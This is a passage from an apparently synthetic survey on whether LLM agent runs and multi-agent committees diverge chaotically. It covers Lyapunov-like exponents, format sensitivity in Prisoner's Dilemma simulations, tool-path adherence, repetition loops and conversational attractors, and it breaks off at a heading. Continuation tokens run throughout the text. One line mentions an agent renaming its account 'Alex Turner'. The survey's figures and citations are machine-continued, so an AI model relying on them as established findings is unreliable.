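Runs separated faster in committees with roles or mixed models, but no faster with both than with roles alone. These differences are uncertain. In the immigration scenario with roles, λ was 0.0838 at temperature 0, 0.0879 at 0.00001 and 0.0400 at 0.0001, although temperature changes this small should hardly matter. If chance can move λ by 0.05, it could also explain the 0.03 gap between the plain committee and the one with roles.

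Committees with roles had a higher λ than committees without roles in six of the 12 scenarios and a lower λ in the other six. The average λ was 0.037 with roles and 0.025 without, and much of that gap comes from the immigration scenario. In that scenario, 45% of the committees with roles made a decision other than the most common one, while all the committees without roles made the same decision.

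GPT-4.1-mini can also contradict itself without a committee. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had models judge the same material repeatedly, and GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts flipped 7.9% of the time at temperature 0. The questions were different, so subtracting this from the 45% would not give the effect of discussion.

In the immigration scenario, differences seem to have spread mainly through the Chair. It changed its preferred option 2.8 times per discussion on average, while every other role did so less than once. When the researchers removed the Chair's special instructions but kept the agent, λ fell from 0.0838 to 0.0304 and all 20 committees reached the same decision. When they removed the rights advocate's instructions, λ fell only to 0.0711 and the decisions stayed about as divided as before. The Chair's effect was in the same direction in all five scenarios where the researchers tested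 it, but its size varied.

The researchers also shortened the agents' memory of earlier arguments from 15 to 3, which lowered λ in all four scenarios they tried. A memory of 1 lowered it in both scenarios where they tested it. This supports their view that committees separate partly because agents keep reusing old arguments, although shorter memory didn't always stop the divergence.

### Is the growth exponential?

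A positive λ shows that D(t) increased, but not that it increased exponentially. The study compared the observed slope with slopes computed after shuffling the order of the rounds. The observed slope was far higher, but any steady increase would pass this test.

The range of possible distances is also small, because preferences for three options add up to 1 and the average distance between 20 committees therefore can't exceed about 0.99. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) notes that in simple systems like Lorenz's, exponential growth ends well before a separation reaches its limit. Fivefold growth within this range leaves little room for a clear exponential curve.

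One can check what λ would be if the growth weren't exponential. Fitting the same straight line to rounds 3 to 20 of three slower kinds of growth gives:

| How the committees separate | D(t) in proportion to | Fitted λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At constant speed | t | 0.102 |
| Like random walks | √t | 0.051 |
| Towards different end points, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each round | 1 − 0.9^t | 0.059 |

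None of these has a constant exponential growth rate, but the fitted values fall in much the same range as the measured ones. The random walk gives 0.051, close to the 0.0541 and 0.0519 measured for committees with roles.

A random walk is a plausible alternative explanation for the divergence on the commercial servers. New rounding differences can enter in every round, and their effects would add up even if the discussion didn't amplify them. For the reworded texts, the third row is more plausible. The scenario text probably stays in the agents' prompts throughout the discussion, so a change in wording can keep pushing a committee in a different direction. That would be a lasting difference in the input, whereas sensitive dependence concerns a difference in the starting state.

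D(t) could also rise because committees switch sides suddenly at different times. Suppose 20 committees start in agreement, one has switched to another option by round 3, and five have switched by round 20. D(t) nearly quadruples between those rounds, although no two committees moved apart gradually.

Another result from the immigration scenario is hard to reconcile with λ being a true Lyapunov exponent. With the same roles and temperature, six different wordings of the text gave a λ of 0.030, compared with 0.084 for repeated runs of one wording. An exponential growth rate shouldn't depend on the size of the initial disturbance, so the difference wouldn't be explained by the researchers' suggestion that rewording is a smaller disturbance than the servers' rounding noise. The reworded runs were also subject to that noise. More likely, the reworded committees started further apart and had less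 room to separate, or six runs are too few to measure the slope.

*Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* found that, even in a chaotic system, fitting one formula to the whole error curve doesn't easily reveal the growth rate of very small errors. Comparing the two halves of a discussion would help, because exponential growth has the same rate in both, whereas linear growth would appear as an exponential rate of 0.16 per round between rounds 3 and 11 and 0.06 between rounds 12 and 20.

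Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim call their exponents "operational instability indices" and say these are not a formal proof of chaos in the strict mathematical sense. Whatever the shape of the curve, the controlled experiment is good evidence that harmless changes to a text can redirect a committee.

### Small design changes in simulated societies

Researchers also use groups of agents to imitate human societies, for instance to study cooperation or political polarisation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues tested whether the results of these simulations still hold after small changes to the simulation. They extended the tests in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026).

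One test used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Two copies of a model played ten rounds, each given a description of itself as a strategic player who wants a high score. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the description was a plain paragraph, but 23.0% of the time when the same content was in bullet points.

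The size of the effect depended on the model. In the October study, the largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points, and presenting the history of earlier rounds differently shifted it by up to 6.2.

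Ye and colleagues compared these results with games against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. Switching from a paragraph to bullet points changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed strategies and 75 points against another copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude (by 46 points) and Gemini (by 29), but smaller for DeepSeek (by 9).

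This tests amplification more directly than the committees' one-shot comparison because the number of rounds stays the same, but two other differences could also affect the result. When two copies played, both had the new description, so the initial change was twice as large. Three of the four fixed strategies also ignore the opponent's moves, while a second model can respond to one betrayal with another.

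Changing the description's format is closer to changing the rule itself than to making a small change in the starting state, because the format stays in the prompt for the whole game. The large shifts in cooperation are also averages over 30 games, so someone who knows the format can predict GPT-5.2's behaviour fairly well. A simulation can therefore depend heavily on a trivial design choice without being chaotic.

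The second test in the October study by Ye and colleagues used a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, who could post, reply and share for 15 rounds. Again, the researchers changed only the format of the agents' descriptions. GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but directed it at the same post or agent only 55.1% of the time. With prose descriptions, they interacted more with agents who disagreed with them, and the network became less divided by opinion. The study doesn't prove that the increased interaction reduced the division.

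The starting network also affected the results in the May study. A slightly larger share of links between like-minded agents raised the proportion of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. A small difference between networks was therefore enough to change whether most interactions stayed within a camp.

The audits didn't always agree. In the May version, showing GPT-5.2's agents more recommended posts made the network significantly more divided, while changing how often agents became active had no significant effect. In the October version, only the change in activity had a significant effect. The two versions may have used different settings, in which case the audit's result depends on those settings too.

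Two other studies show that opinions in a simulated population can depend heavily on the agents' instructions and on the model. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that instructions about how a simulated person thinks, rather than demographic labels alone, were the main cause of polarised networks. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) found that a simulated population high in the personality trait openness had more extreme opinions than a baseline population. This effect persisted under seven changes to the set-up, including a different network, memory and temperature, but it reversed with a Qwen model.

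## What keeps runs together or brings them back

Runs of the coding model Devstral-2 usually split early, yet it solved about half of its tasks in all five attempts. Many differences in wording therefore don't change whether a task is solved. This is partly because most tokens score well above their alternatives, so small disturbances don't change which token is chosen, but something must also lead runs to the same result after they have split.

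### Tasks leave few routes to success

An agent has to read a file before correcting it, and find a customer's address before emailing the customer. Such dependencies limit how much two successful runs can differ. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for this limit in the records of Toolathlon, a set of 108 test tasks that use ordinary software such as calendars, online shops and spreadsheets. Twenty-two models had attempted each task three times, and a typical task takes about 20 turns.

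Lee compared runs by the set of tools they used and ignored the order of the calls and their arguments. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one run searches the web, reads a file, writes a file and sends an email, while another does the first three and then updates a calendar. Together they use five tools and share three of them, so J = 0.6. In 58% of the tasks with enough successful runs to compare, the average similarity between successful runs was above 0.6, even though the runs came from different models. Similarity was unrelated to how often models solved the task.

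Lee defines a task's "canonical path" as the unordered set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used. A run's adherence is the Jaccard similarity between that set and the set of tools the run used. To avoid circularity, Lee judged each model against a path derived only from other model families.

In 488 combinations of model and task, the three runs included both successes and failures. The successful runs stayed closer to the path on average, with adherence 0.060 higher than the failed runs. Lee estimates that this difference corresponds to a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher. The link is weak, since the successful runs had higher adherence in only 59.8% of the combinations.

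In one example, the model GLM-4.6 had to collect data about a GitHub project and save it to a file. The canonical path was to fetch the data in a structured format, write the file and declare the task done. One run did this in six steps. Another made the same first five choices but then fetched a web page, made 32 more calls outside the canonical path and never wrote the file.

### Does leaving the path cause failure?

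Lee argues that trying unusual tools makes a run more likely to fail. Each comparison used the same model and task, so only random sampling could have made the runs differ, and Lee treats this as a natural experiment. But sampling affects everything about a run, not only its choice of tools. A model that misreads a spreadsheet may try unusual tools and fail, both because of the misreading. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference of this kind could explain the result.

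Causation could also run the other way, because an agent that is already stuck will try other tools. An agent that gives up also never calls the tools that finish the task, which automatically lowers the run's adherence. In the GitHub example, writing the file was both part of the canonical path and the goal of the task.

The timing fits these explanations at least as well as Lee's. Successful and failed runs had about the same adherence through the first half of the run. The gap in adherence was 0.015 at the three-quarter mark and 0.039 at the end. Lee takes this as evidence against a single early mistake causing the failures, but most early mistakes can't be detected from tool names. The failed Django run, for instance, searched and edited much as the successful one did.

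Lee also estimates the benefit of restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the three-quarter mark. Their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7% if the new runs followed the path as closely as successful runs do. But the average run in these mixed combinations succeeds about 49% of the time, so roughly half of the gain would come from trying again. A better test, which Lee proposes but hasn't carried out, would copy a run at that point and steer only one of the copies back to the path.

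The same data contain some evidence that agents return to the path without help. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too, against a baseline of 18.1%. That gives about a 41% chance of another off-path call and a 59% chance that the agent returns at once. By these figures the disturbance fades, although Lee calls it "self-reinforcing". If each call depended only on the one before it, the extra risk would fall to 0.227² ≈ 5 points after two calls and about 1 point after three.

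The failed GitHub run doesn't fit this pattern. If each off-path call had a 41% chance of being followed by another, the probability of the run's 32 further off-path calls in a row would be below one in a trillion. Most departures are probably brief, while a few runs get stuck.

### Tests, error messages and self-correction

An agent can correct a mistake only if it reads some sign of it, such as an error message, a failed test or a file that doesn't look right. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and fixes an existing one with probability r. In a long run, the share of steps at which no mistake is outstanding approaches

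r / (ε + r)

With ε = 1% and r = 20%, this is 95%, however long the run is.

Some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account, can't be fixed. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and one mistake in ten is of this kind, the chance of avoiding all of them for 500 steps is 0.999^500 ≈ 61%. Most of the remaining risk then comes from irreversible actions, and better self-correction does little to reduce it.

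Correcting errors would also bring two runs closer together. If one run breaks a file and then repairs it after a failed test, its files may end up the same as those of a run that never broke anything, but its context will still contain the error message and the repair.

The size of r for real agents is unclear, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Adherence mattered less for success on longer tasks, which Lee attributes to more opportunities to recover, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Off-path calls were slightly less persistent in successful runs than in failed ones.

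Error messages alone don't seem to be enough to bring a run back. After an error, agents called the same failed tool again about 47% of the time, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also found that agents tended to ignore contradictions, but it studied only failed runs, so it can't show how often correction works.

Checking can also keep a model from reaching an answer. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 school maths problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens each. At a temperature of 0.2, the model kept repeating the same step in slightly different words, and it ran out of tokens on 13 problems. It reached the answer on 28% of the problems, compared with 61% at a temperature of 0.6. With so few problems, this difference could be due to chance.

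### Repetition loops

Language models sometimes write the same phrase or sentence over and over. In dynamical terms, such a loop is an attractor, a pattern that many trajectories move towards. Farid gave 40 prompts to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and to Pythia-160M, which is about the same size. With greedy decoding, each model ended in a loop on 37 of the 40 prompts. The repeated passage was typically 22 or 23 tokens long.

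With sampling, the model has a chance to leave the loop at every token. Suppose the token that continues the loop has only one serious competitor, and the logit margin between them is Δ. The softmax formula gives the competitor a probability of

P(leave) = e^(−Δ/T) / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

which is close to e^(−Δ/T) when Δ is much larger than T. A real loop has many positions and many competitors, but at low temperatures the smallest margin dominates. Chemists know this formula as the Arrhenius law, in which a reaction's rate depends in the same way on an energy barrier and the temperature.

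The margin grows as the loop repeats. The table combines Farid's median values for the smallest margin in GPT-2's loops with the formula above.

| Repetition | Smallest margin (median) | Chance of leaving at T = 0.5 | Chance of leaving at T = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd | 0.36 | 33% | 41% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.07% | 2.6% |

By the 20th repetition at T = 0.5, the model would need about 1,400 more repetitions on average to leave the loop at this one weak point. Farid's simplified model of GPT-2 assumes three such points per repetition, which reduces the average to fewer than 500.

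The escape formula follows almost directly from softmax, so Farid's measurements of it mainly check the arithmetic. The main discovery is that the margin grows as the passage repeats. Each repetition adds another copy to the context, and the model assigns a higher probability to the passage continuing. The margin was larger in the sixth repetition than in the second for all 36 GPT-2 loops that lasted long enough. In most loops it then levelled off, typically at about 4.2. A model that samples at any temperature above zero will therefore leave such a loop eventually, but the text may reach its length limit long before then.

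Text can stay repetitive after it leaves a loop. When Farid raised the temperature as soon as a loop began, the share of GPT-2 texts that ended in a loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The earlier copies of the repeated text remained in the context and kept influencing what came next.

These are very small models. Within the Pythia family, the final margin rose from 3.0 for the model with 70 million parameters to 4.8 for the one with a billion, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Farid also quotes DeepSeek's recommendation to run its much larger reasoning model, R1, at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent "endless repetitions".

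When two runs fall into the same loop, they write the same text, at least until one of them escapes. If they fall into different loops, their texts stay different, but the difference stops growing.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Whole texts can also repeat. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each version resembled the one from two rounds before, even though a sentence has a great many paraphrases. In a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", and then "serves as a safeguard" again.

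Wang and colleagues measured this with a score:

τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_(i−2))

where T_i is the text after round i and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An exact two-step cycle scores 1. The score was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama-3-70B. A text that had simply stopped changing would also score 1, but successive versions differed more than versions two rounds apart, so the texts really did alternate.

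The cycles survived a good deal of interference:

- Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73. Swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.
- Alternating between four models, or between four differently worded instructions, left the cycle in place.
- A higher temperature made the versions differ more, but the alternation continued until the text became nonsense.
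- When the new version had to differ from the previous two, the text settled into a cycle of three.

In every round the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which favours cycles. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the pattern. Paraphrasing is also reversible, because if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth. Most agent steps bring in new information from outside, so the result may not carry over to them.

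### Where long conversations end

Two copies of a model that talk to each other without a task often drift towards a recognisable end state. The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" attractor, which Anthropic described in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher behind the experiments recalls that basically all of the conversations turned to consciousness and philosophy, then to mutual gratitude, and then to something like bliss. They differed in flavour and in exactly where they ended.

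Giving models a task doesn't always keep them out of this state. Nautilus quotes Anthropic's finding that models entered it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that assigned them specific tasks or roles.

The end state varies between models, even those from the same company. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* describes tests of seven Claude models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (35%). For Opus 4.6 it was performativity (46%), roughly whether the model's words are only a performance, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50%).

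Models from other companies can also reach the bliss state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, let copies of six models from six companies talk for 60 messages, and several converged on that state.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for end states in more ordinary conversations. Two copies of a model debated controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing for and one against. Ko and Geiping converted each response into a vector of 384 numbers that reflects its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Debates by different models started in the same region and moved apart. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, each model's debates ended up in a similar region each time.

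Their main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between one model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own end points. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as separation. If W_A and W_B are the two spreads and D is the distance between the two centres, the score works out as

S = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

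so it can never be below 1. Two models with exactly the same end points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

The differences in style are more convincing. On a scale from 0 to 1, another language model rated how much the speakers agreed with each other at 0.84 for Nemotron and 0.12 for Grok 4.1.

Debate usually reduced the differences between models but seldom removed them. When two different models debated, their final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano the most.

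### Groups that settle between hidden anchors

The committees in the previous section often drifted apart, but a group can also settle. In Pokharel and Dantu's model, an agent's opinion moves towards what it reads from another agent and towards a fixed anchor of its own:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + α · (x_j(k) − x_i(k)) + β_i · (b_i − x_i(k))

Here x_i is agent i's opinion, x_j is the opinion of the agent whose answers it reads, b_i is the anchor, and α and β_i are the strengths of the two pulls. If the opinions have stopped changing, the two pulls cancel, and

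x_i = (α · x_j + β_i · b_i) / (α + β_i)

Each agent's final opinion is a weighted average of its own anchor and another agent's final opinion, so no final opinion can be above the highest anchor or below the lowest.

Suppose two agents read each other's answers, and each is pulled equally toward its own anchor and the other's opinion. If the anchors are 0.9 and 0.7, the opinions settle at about 0.83 and 0.77, even if both agents start at 0.5.

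Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from 30 discussions per model. The final opinions were inside the anchors' range in 74% of runs for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, and in 60% for gpt-oss-20b. These figures somewhat overstate how well the anchor model performs, because the researchers fitted the anchors to the same discussions.

On discussions held out from the fit, anchors clearly helped only for Llama, where they raised the explained share of the variation in opinion changes from 5% to 44%. The evidence for anchors therefore comes from one model and one medical task, and nobody has shown that an anchor corresponds to anything inside the model.

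### Same result, different route

Two trajectories can keep moving apart while their results stay the same. A test suite checks only whether a program works, so thousands of different programs can get the same result. This is why changing the number format altered most of Qwen2.5-3B's programming answers but hardly any of their test results.

Runs can also agree because they all fail. In Toolathlon, 65% of model-task combinations failed in all three runs, while 12.5% succeeded in all three.

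An anchor can also pull a group towards a wrong answer. Llama's anchors were the furthest from its agents' first opinions, and its groups favoured the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, against 57% for each of the other two models. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" was also highly predictable once it started waiting for a reply.

A strange end state isn't necessarily dangerous, though. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models hazardous requests after the models had talked with copies of themselves. The conversations increased the share of safe responses, and the bliss state produced the safest responses overall. The tests didn't measure whether an agent in that state would still finish its work.

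## Whether the measured divergence is chaos in the strict sense

Agent runs often split and stay apart, but that alone doesn't make them chaotic. Chaos requires a deterministic rule, sensitivity to arbitrarily small differences, and bounded motion that never settles into repetition. Physicists usually also expect nearby trajectories to separate exponentially. A language model could meet some of these conditions but not others.

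### A deterministic rule

Chaos in the strict sense requires a deterministic system. An open model meets this condition if it uses greedy decoding and adds numbers in a fixed order, and exact reruns can confirm this. For a whole agent, the tools have to be repeatable too.

A sampled run is as deterministic as a greedy one if the agent's state includes the state of the random number generator, which is a deterministic program that starts from a seed. But even nearby seeds such as 41 and 42 produce unrelated random numbers, so two runs with these seeds usually split almost at once. That sensitivity comes from the generator, not the model, so a test of the model needs to use the same random numbers in both runs.

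### Arbitrarily small differences

Experiments that change a word can't test for this kind of sensitivity, because text can't change by less than one token. Perturbing the model's internal vectors gets closer to the definition, but in Llama-3.1-8B, shifts below roughly 10^-10 didn't change any bit of the final vector. Strictly speaking, then, no program on a digital computer has sensitive dependence, not even one that iterates the logistic map. The logistic map's exact equation is still chaotic, and the program follows it closely for a while. For a language model, the useful question is therefore whether its exact equations are sensitive.

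Under greedy decoding, whether the divergence is chaos in the strict sense depends on the logit margins, which are the gaps between the logits of the two best tokens at each step. If a model calculates with unlimited precision and its two best tokens never tie in the first 1,000 tokens, every sufficiently small change to the prompt's vectors leaves all 1,000 tokens the same. A longer text may contain a narrower margin, so the change may have to be smaller to leave the text the same. If the largest change that has no effect shrinks towards zero as the text grows, the text is sensitive to initial conditions in the textbook sense. If the text ends, or enters a loop with wide margins, it may not be. Jaca and colleagues measured divergence for perturbations between 0.00025 and 0.0005, which is too narrow a range to show which case is typical.

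### Exponential growth across layers

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, concluded that language models are chaotic systems. They defined a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for the growth of a difference from layer m to layer n:

λ_(m,n) = lim_(|δ_m| → 0) 1/(n − m) · ln(|δ_(m,n)| / |δ_m|)

Here δ_m is a small change to the output of layer m, and δ_(m,n) is the resulting change at layer n. The formula looks like the ordinary Lyapunov exponent with layers in place of time steps. But the tested model has only 40 layers, each with its own weights, so each layer applies a different rule and there is no long run to average over.

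They gave the model the sentence "Cats are animals" and changed one number in the output of layer 10, 20, 30 or 39, either by 0.01 or by 1%. They marked each position in the next layer's output as divergent if its number changed by more than the original change, and as convergent otherwise. Most positions converged in the shallower layers, while many diverged in the deeper ones.

These labels don't translate directly into growth rates. A change to one number spreads over the 5,120 numbers in a token's vector. If the change spreads evenly and its total length grows tenfold, each number changes by only 10/√5120 ≈ 0.14 times the original amount. Every position would then count as convergent, even though the total change had grown. The vectors also become about 8% longer per layer after layer 10, so a difference that keeps its size relative to the vector grows by 8% too. The normalisation before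 the next block cancels this kind of growth.

Li and colleagues also set the smallest 5% of the numbers in every layer's output to zero. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions, but altering every layer's output changes the model's update rule rather than its initial conditions.

### Exponential growth across generated text

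For an agent, the growth of divergence over generated tokens matters more than its growth over layers. Li and colleagues define a second exponent for growth over tokens but report no values. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to their runs, but the curves matched poorly because the texts split suddenly.

A sudden split between two runs is a discontinuity, and it can produce a positive exponent that is only weak evidence of chaos. Suppose the runs first reach a near tie between candidate tokens at token 100, where the difference between them jumps to 1. If the initial difference was 10^-4, the formula gives λ = ln(10^4)/100 ≈ 0.09. If it was 10^-8 and still large enough to change the token, λ ≈ 0.18. A true Lyapunov exponent wouldn't depend on the size of the initial difference. The exponents for committees of agents don't establish chaos either, because growth slower than exponential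 gives similar values.

In November 2026, Farid wrote that the exponent for generation "has not been measured for language models" and listed it as an open problem. In the same paper, Farid counts the divergence of nearby generations as measured. Both can be true because researchers have seen texts diverge without finding a reliable rate at which small errors grow. Farid suggests that existing algorithms could compute the full set of exponents for models the size of GPT-2, which would show how many directions expand during generation.

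### Motion that stays bounded and never repeats

Normalisation keeps the inputs to a model's blocks within bounds, but an agent's environment may be unbounded. For example, the money in a simulated shop can keep growing.

Greedy decoding with a limited context fails the requirement that a chaotic system never repeat itself. If the model reads only its last L tokens and has a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible full contexts. Each context always has the same successor, so once one recurs, the text repeats forever. With a vocabulary of 151,936 and a window of 3,096 tokens, this must happen within about 10^16,042 steps. That bound is too large to matter in practice, although small models often fall into loops within a few hundred tokens for other reasons. A context that grows without limit never repeats, but this isn't enough to make the system chaotic, since the values under the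 non-chaotic rule x → x + 1 never repeat either.

Jaca and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in the model's vector for the newest token. Among other tools, they used the recurrence plot, a square grid with the positions in the text along both sides. A cell is black if the vectors at its two positions are close together. Periodic motion produces long diagonal lines, because if the vectors at positions 10 and 30 are close, so are those at 11 and 31, and so on. Independent random points produce scattered black cells. Chaotic systems typically produce short diagonals, because similar states stay together for a while and then separate.

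The plots from the first layer of their small reasoning model looked like noise. Those from the last layer had many short diagonals of different lengths, blocks where the text stayed on one subject, and grid patterns where the model wrote lists.

Short diagonals can also occur in a random process. Farid measured the share of black cells that lie on diagonals, for GPT-2 and for a randomly forced mechanical oscillator. The median for GPT-2 was 67% at a temperature of 0.3, 32% at 0.9 and 17% at 1.6. For the oscillator it was 42% even when noise dominated the motion. Diagonals therefore show that a sequence has structure, but not that the rule that produced it is deterministic or chaotic.

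The other tool was the correlation dimension, which measures how fully a set of points fills the space around it. One counts the share C(ε) of pairs of points that are closer than ε and looks for a range where

C(ε) ∝ ε^D

For points spread evenly along a line, doubling ε doubles the number of pairs within ε of each other, so D = 1. On a flat surface the number quadruples, so D = 2. Many chaotic systems trace out a fractal, for which D is usually not a whole number.

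The vectors resembled random ones in the first layer, but in the last layer their dimension was much lower than the 1,536 numbers in each vector would allow. Jaca and colleagues treat this low value as a sign of deterministic structure rather than a precise dimension, because it depends on the choice of distance.

A low dimension is partly unavoidable in a short text. With 3,000 tokens there are about 4.5 million pairs, so over a tenfold range of distances the method can't detect a dimension above about 6.7. The contrast with random vectors is more informative, but periodic motion also has a low dimension. The pattern in the last layer broke down when Jaca and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. They think randomness suppressed the chaos, but it could also be that greedy text is more repetitive, which would lower the dimension without any chaos.

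### A continuous version that does look chaotic

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the step that makes text discrete. Ordinary generation chooses one token and feeds its vector back into the model. Jones instead fed back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

F(x) = Σ_v p_v(x) · e_v

Here x is the current input vector, e_v is the vector for token v, and p_v(x) is that token's probability. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the next input lies between their two vectors, closer to "cat". The prompt stays fixed and each new vector replaces the previous one, so the context doesn't grow. Some experimental reasoning methods, such as Soft Thinking, feed similar averages back into the model.

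This system is much closer to the textbook definition of chaos. The rule is smooth and deterministic, and an average of token vectors can't leave the region those vectors enclose. Jones also did the main calculations with 64-bit numbers, which can represent very small differences.

Jones varied the temperature and added a fixed "steering" vector of varying strength inside the model. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the loop settled into repetition at some settings and wandered irregularly at others. In one region, 30% of settings had a positive exponent and no repeating pattern of up to 32 steps. The exponents at three chaotic settings were 0.098, 0.196 and 0.437 per step, so a small difference doubled about every 7, 3.5 and 1.6 steps. Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. With steering, the same behaviour appeared in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

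The loop also reached chaos through period doubling, a well-known route. As the steering strength changed, a pattern that repeated every 3 steps began to repeat every 6, then every 12, and so on through nine doublings. The gaps in steering strength between successive doublings shrank by a factor that approached 4.6688. This is close to Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692, which is the theoretical value for the logistic map and many other systems. Ordinary noise would be very unlikely to produce this agreement.

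Even here the evidence for chaos is numerical. Jones proved that three repeating orbits exist, but did not prove that any orbit is chaotic. Jones also followed 192 apparently chaotic settings from the region for 100,000 steps, and 49 eventually began to repeat, in one case after tens of thousands of steps.

The experiment also shows how easily simpler tests can mislead:

- **Growth over one step.** Along one stable repeating orbit, every step stretched some direction by a factor between 1.2 and 21, yet every direction shrank over the full cycle of eight steps. Growth from one layer to the next, which Li and colleagues measured, may likewise fail to add up.
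- **Correlation dimension.** One chaotic set of states had no range of distances over which the correlation dimension could be read off.
- **Repeating text.** In 65 of 182 chaotic cases along one line of settings, the most probable token repeated in a perfect pattern for 2,000 steps while the probabilities behind it kept changing irregularly.

Jones doesn't claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic in this sense, and the mathematics gives a reason for caution. When one token leads by a margin Δ, the averaging step multiplies a small difference by a factor proportional to e^(−Δ/T)/T at low temperatures. For a margin of 3, e^(−Δ/T)/T is about 0.005 at T = 0.5 and 10^-12 at T = 0.1. At an exact tie, the factor is proportional to 1/T, which grows without limit as T approaches 0. So at temperature 0, small differences disappear when the model chooses a token, except at a tie, where they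 can change which token it chooses. In ordinary generation, they can still survive in the stored vectors of the prompt.

Chaos in the continuous loop also didn't help predict ordinary answers. Jones had Qwen2.5-7B multiply 4,000 pairs of two-digit numbers. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts whose continuous loop was chaotic, but the gap vanished after adjusting for problem difficulty.

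### Measuring growth when states are discrete

Physicists have tools that don't require infinitely small differences. The finite-size Lyapunov exponent measures the time τ that a difference takes to grow from Δ to rΔ, for a chosen factor r:

λ(Δ) = ln(r) / average of τ(Δ)

For an agent, Δ could be the share of lines that differ between two runs' files. Suppose this share takes 5 steps to grow from 1% to 2%, 10 more to reach 4% and another 20 to reach 8%. The finite-size exponents are then 0.14, 0.07 and 0.035 per step. Exponential growth would keep the exponent constant, but here it halves each time the share doubles because the growth is linear. A growth rate is meaningful only between the smallest possible difference, which is one token or one line, and the typical distance between unrelated runs.

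The finite-size exponent can also detect behaviour that the ordinary exponent misses. In some systems with discontinuities, infinitely small errors shrink while larger ones grow, so the motion is irregular despite a negative Lyapunov exponent. Physicists call this "stable chaos". Greedy decoding resembles such a system, although nobody has shown that it meets the definition.

Researchers have used a simpler method, damage spreading, on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each containing 0 or 1, with a rule that updates each cell based on its neighbours. The researcher copies the cells, flips one in the copy, runs both versions and counts the cells that differ. If the rule involves chance, both versions get the same random numbers.

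Suppose every cell in a row is 0 and one is flipped to 1. If each cell takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours, the difference disappears in one step. If each cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise, the difference spreads by one cell per step in both directions, so at most 2t + 1 cells can differ after t steps. A discrete system can therefore be very sensitive to a small change without the difference growing exponentially.

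In an agent, the "cells" could be files, tool calls and messages. Researchers would measure how many later items each changed item directly changes. If the average is 0.8, one change leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 changed items in total, including the original. If the average stays above 1, the damage can spread through the run. Researchers would have to count changes in the context and the environment separately, because damage can disappear from the files but remain in the context.

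### Rounding noise and chaos together

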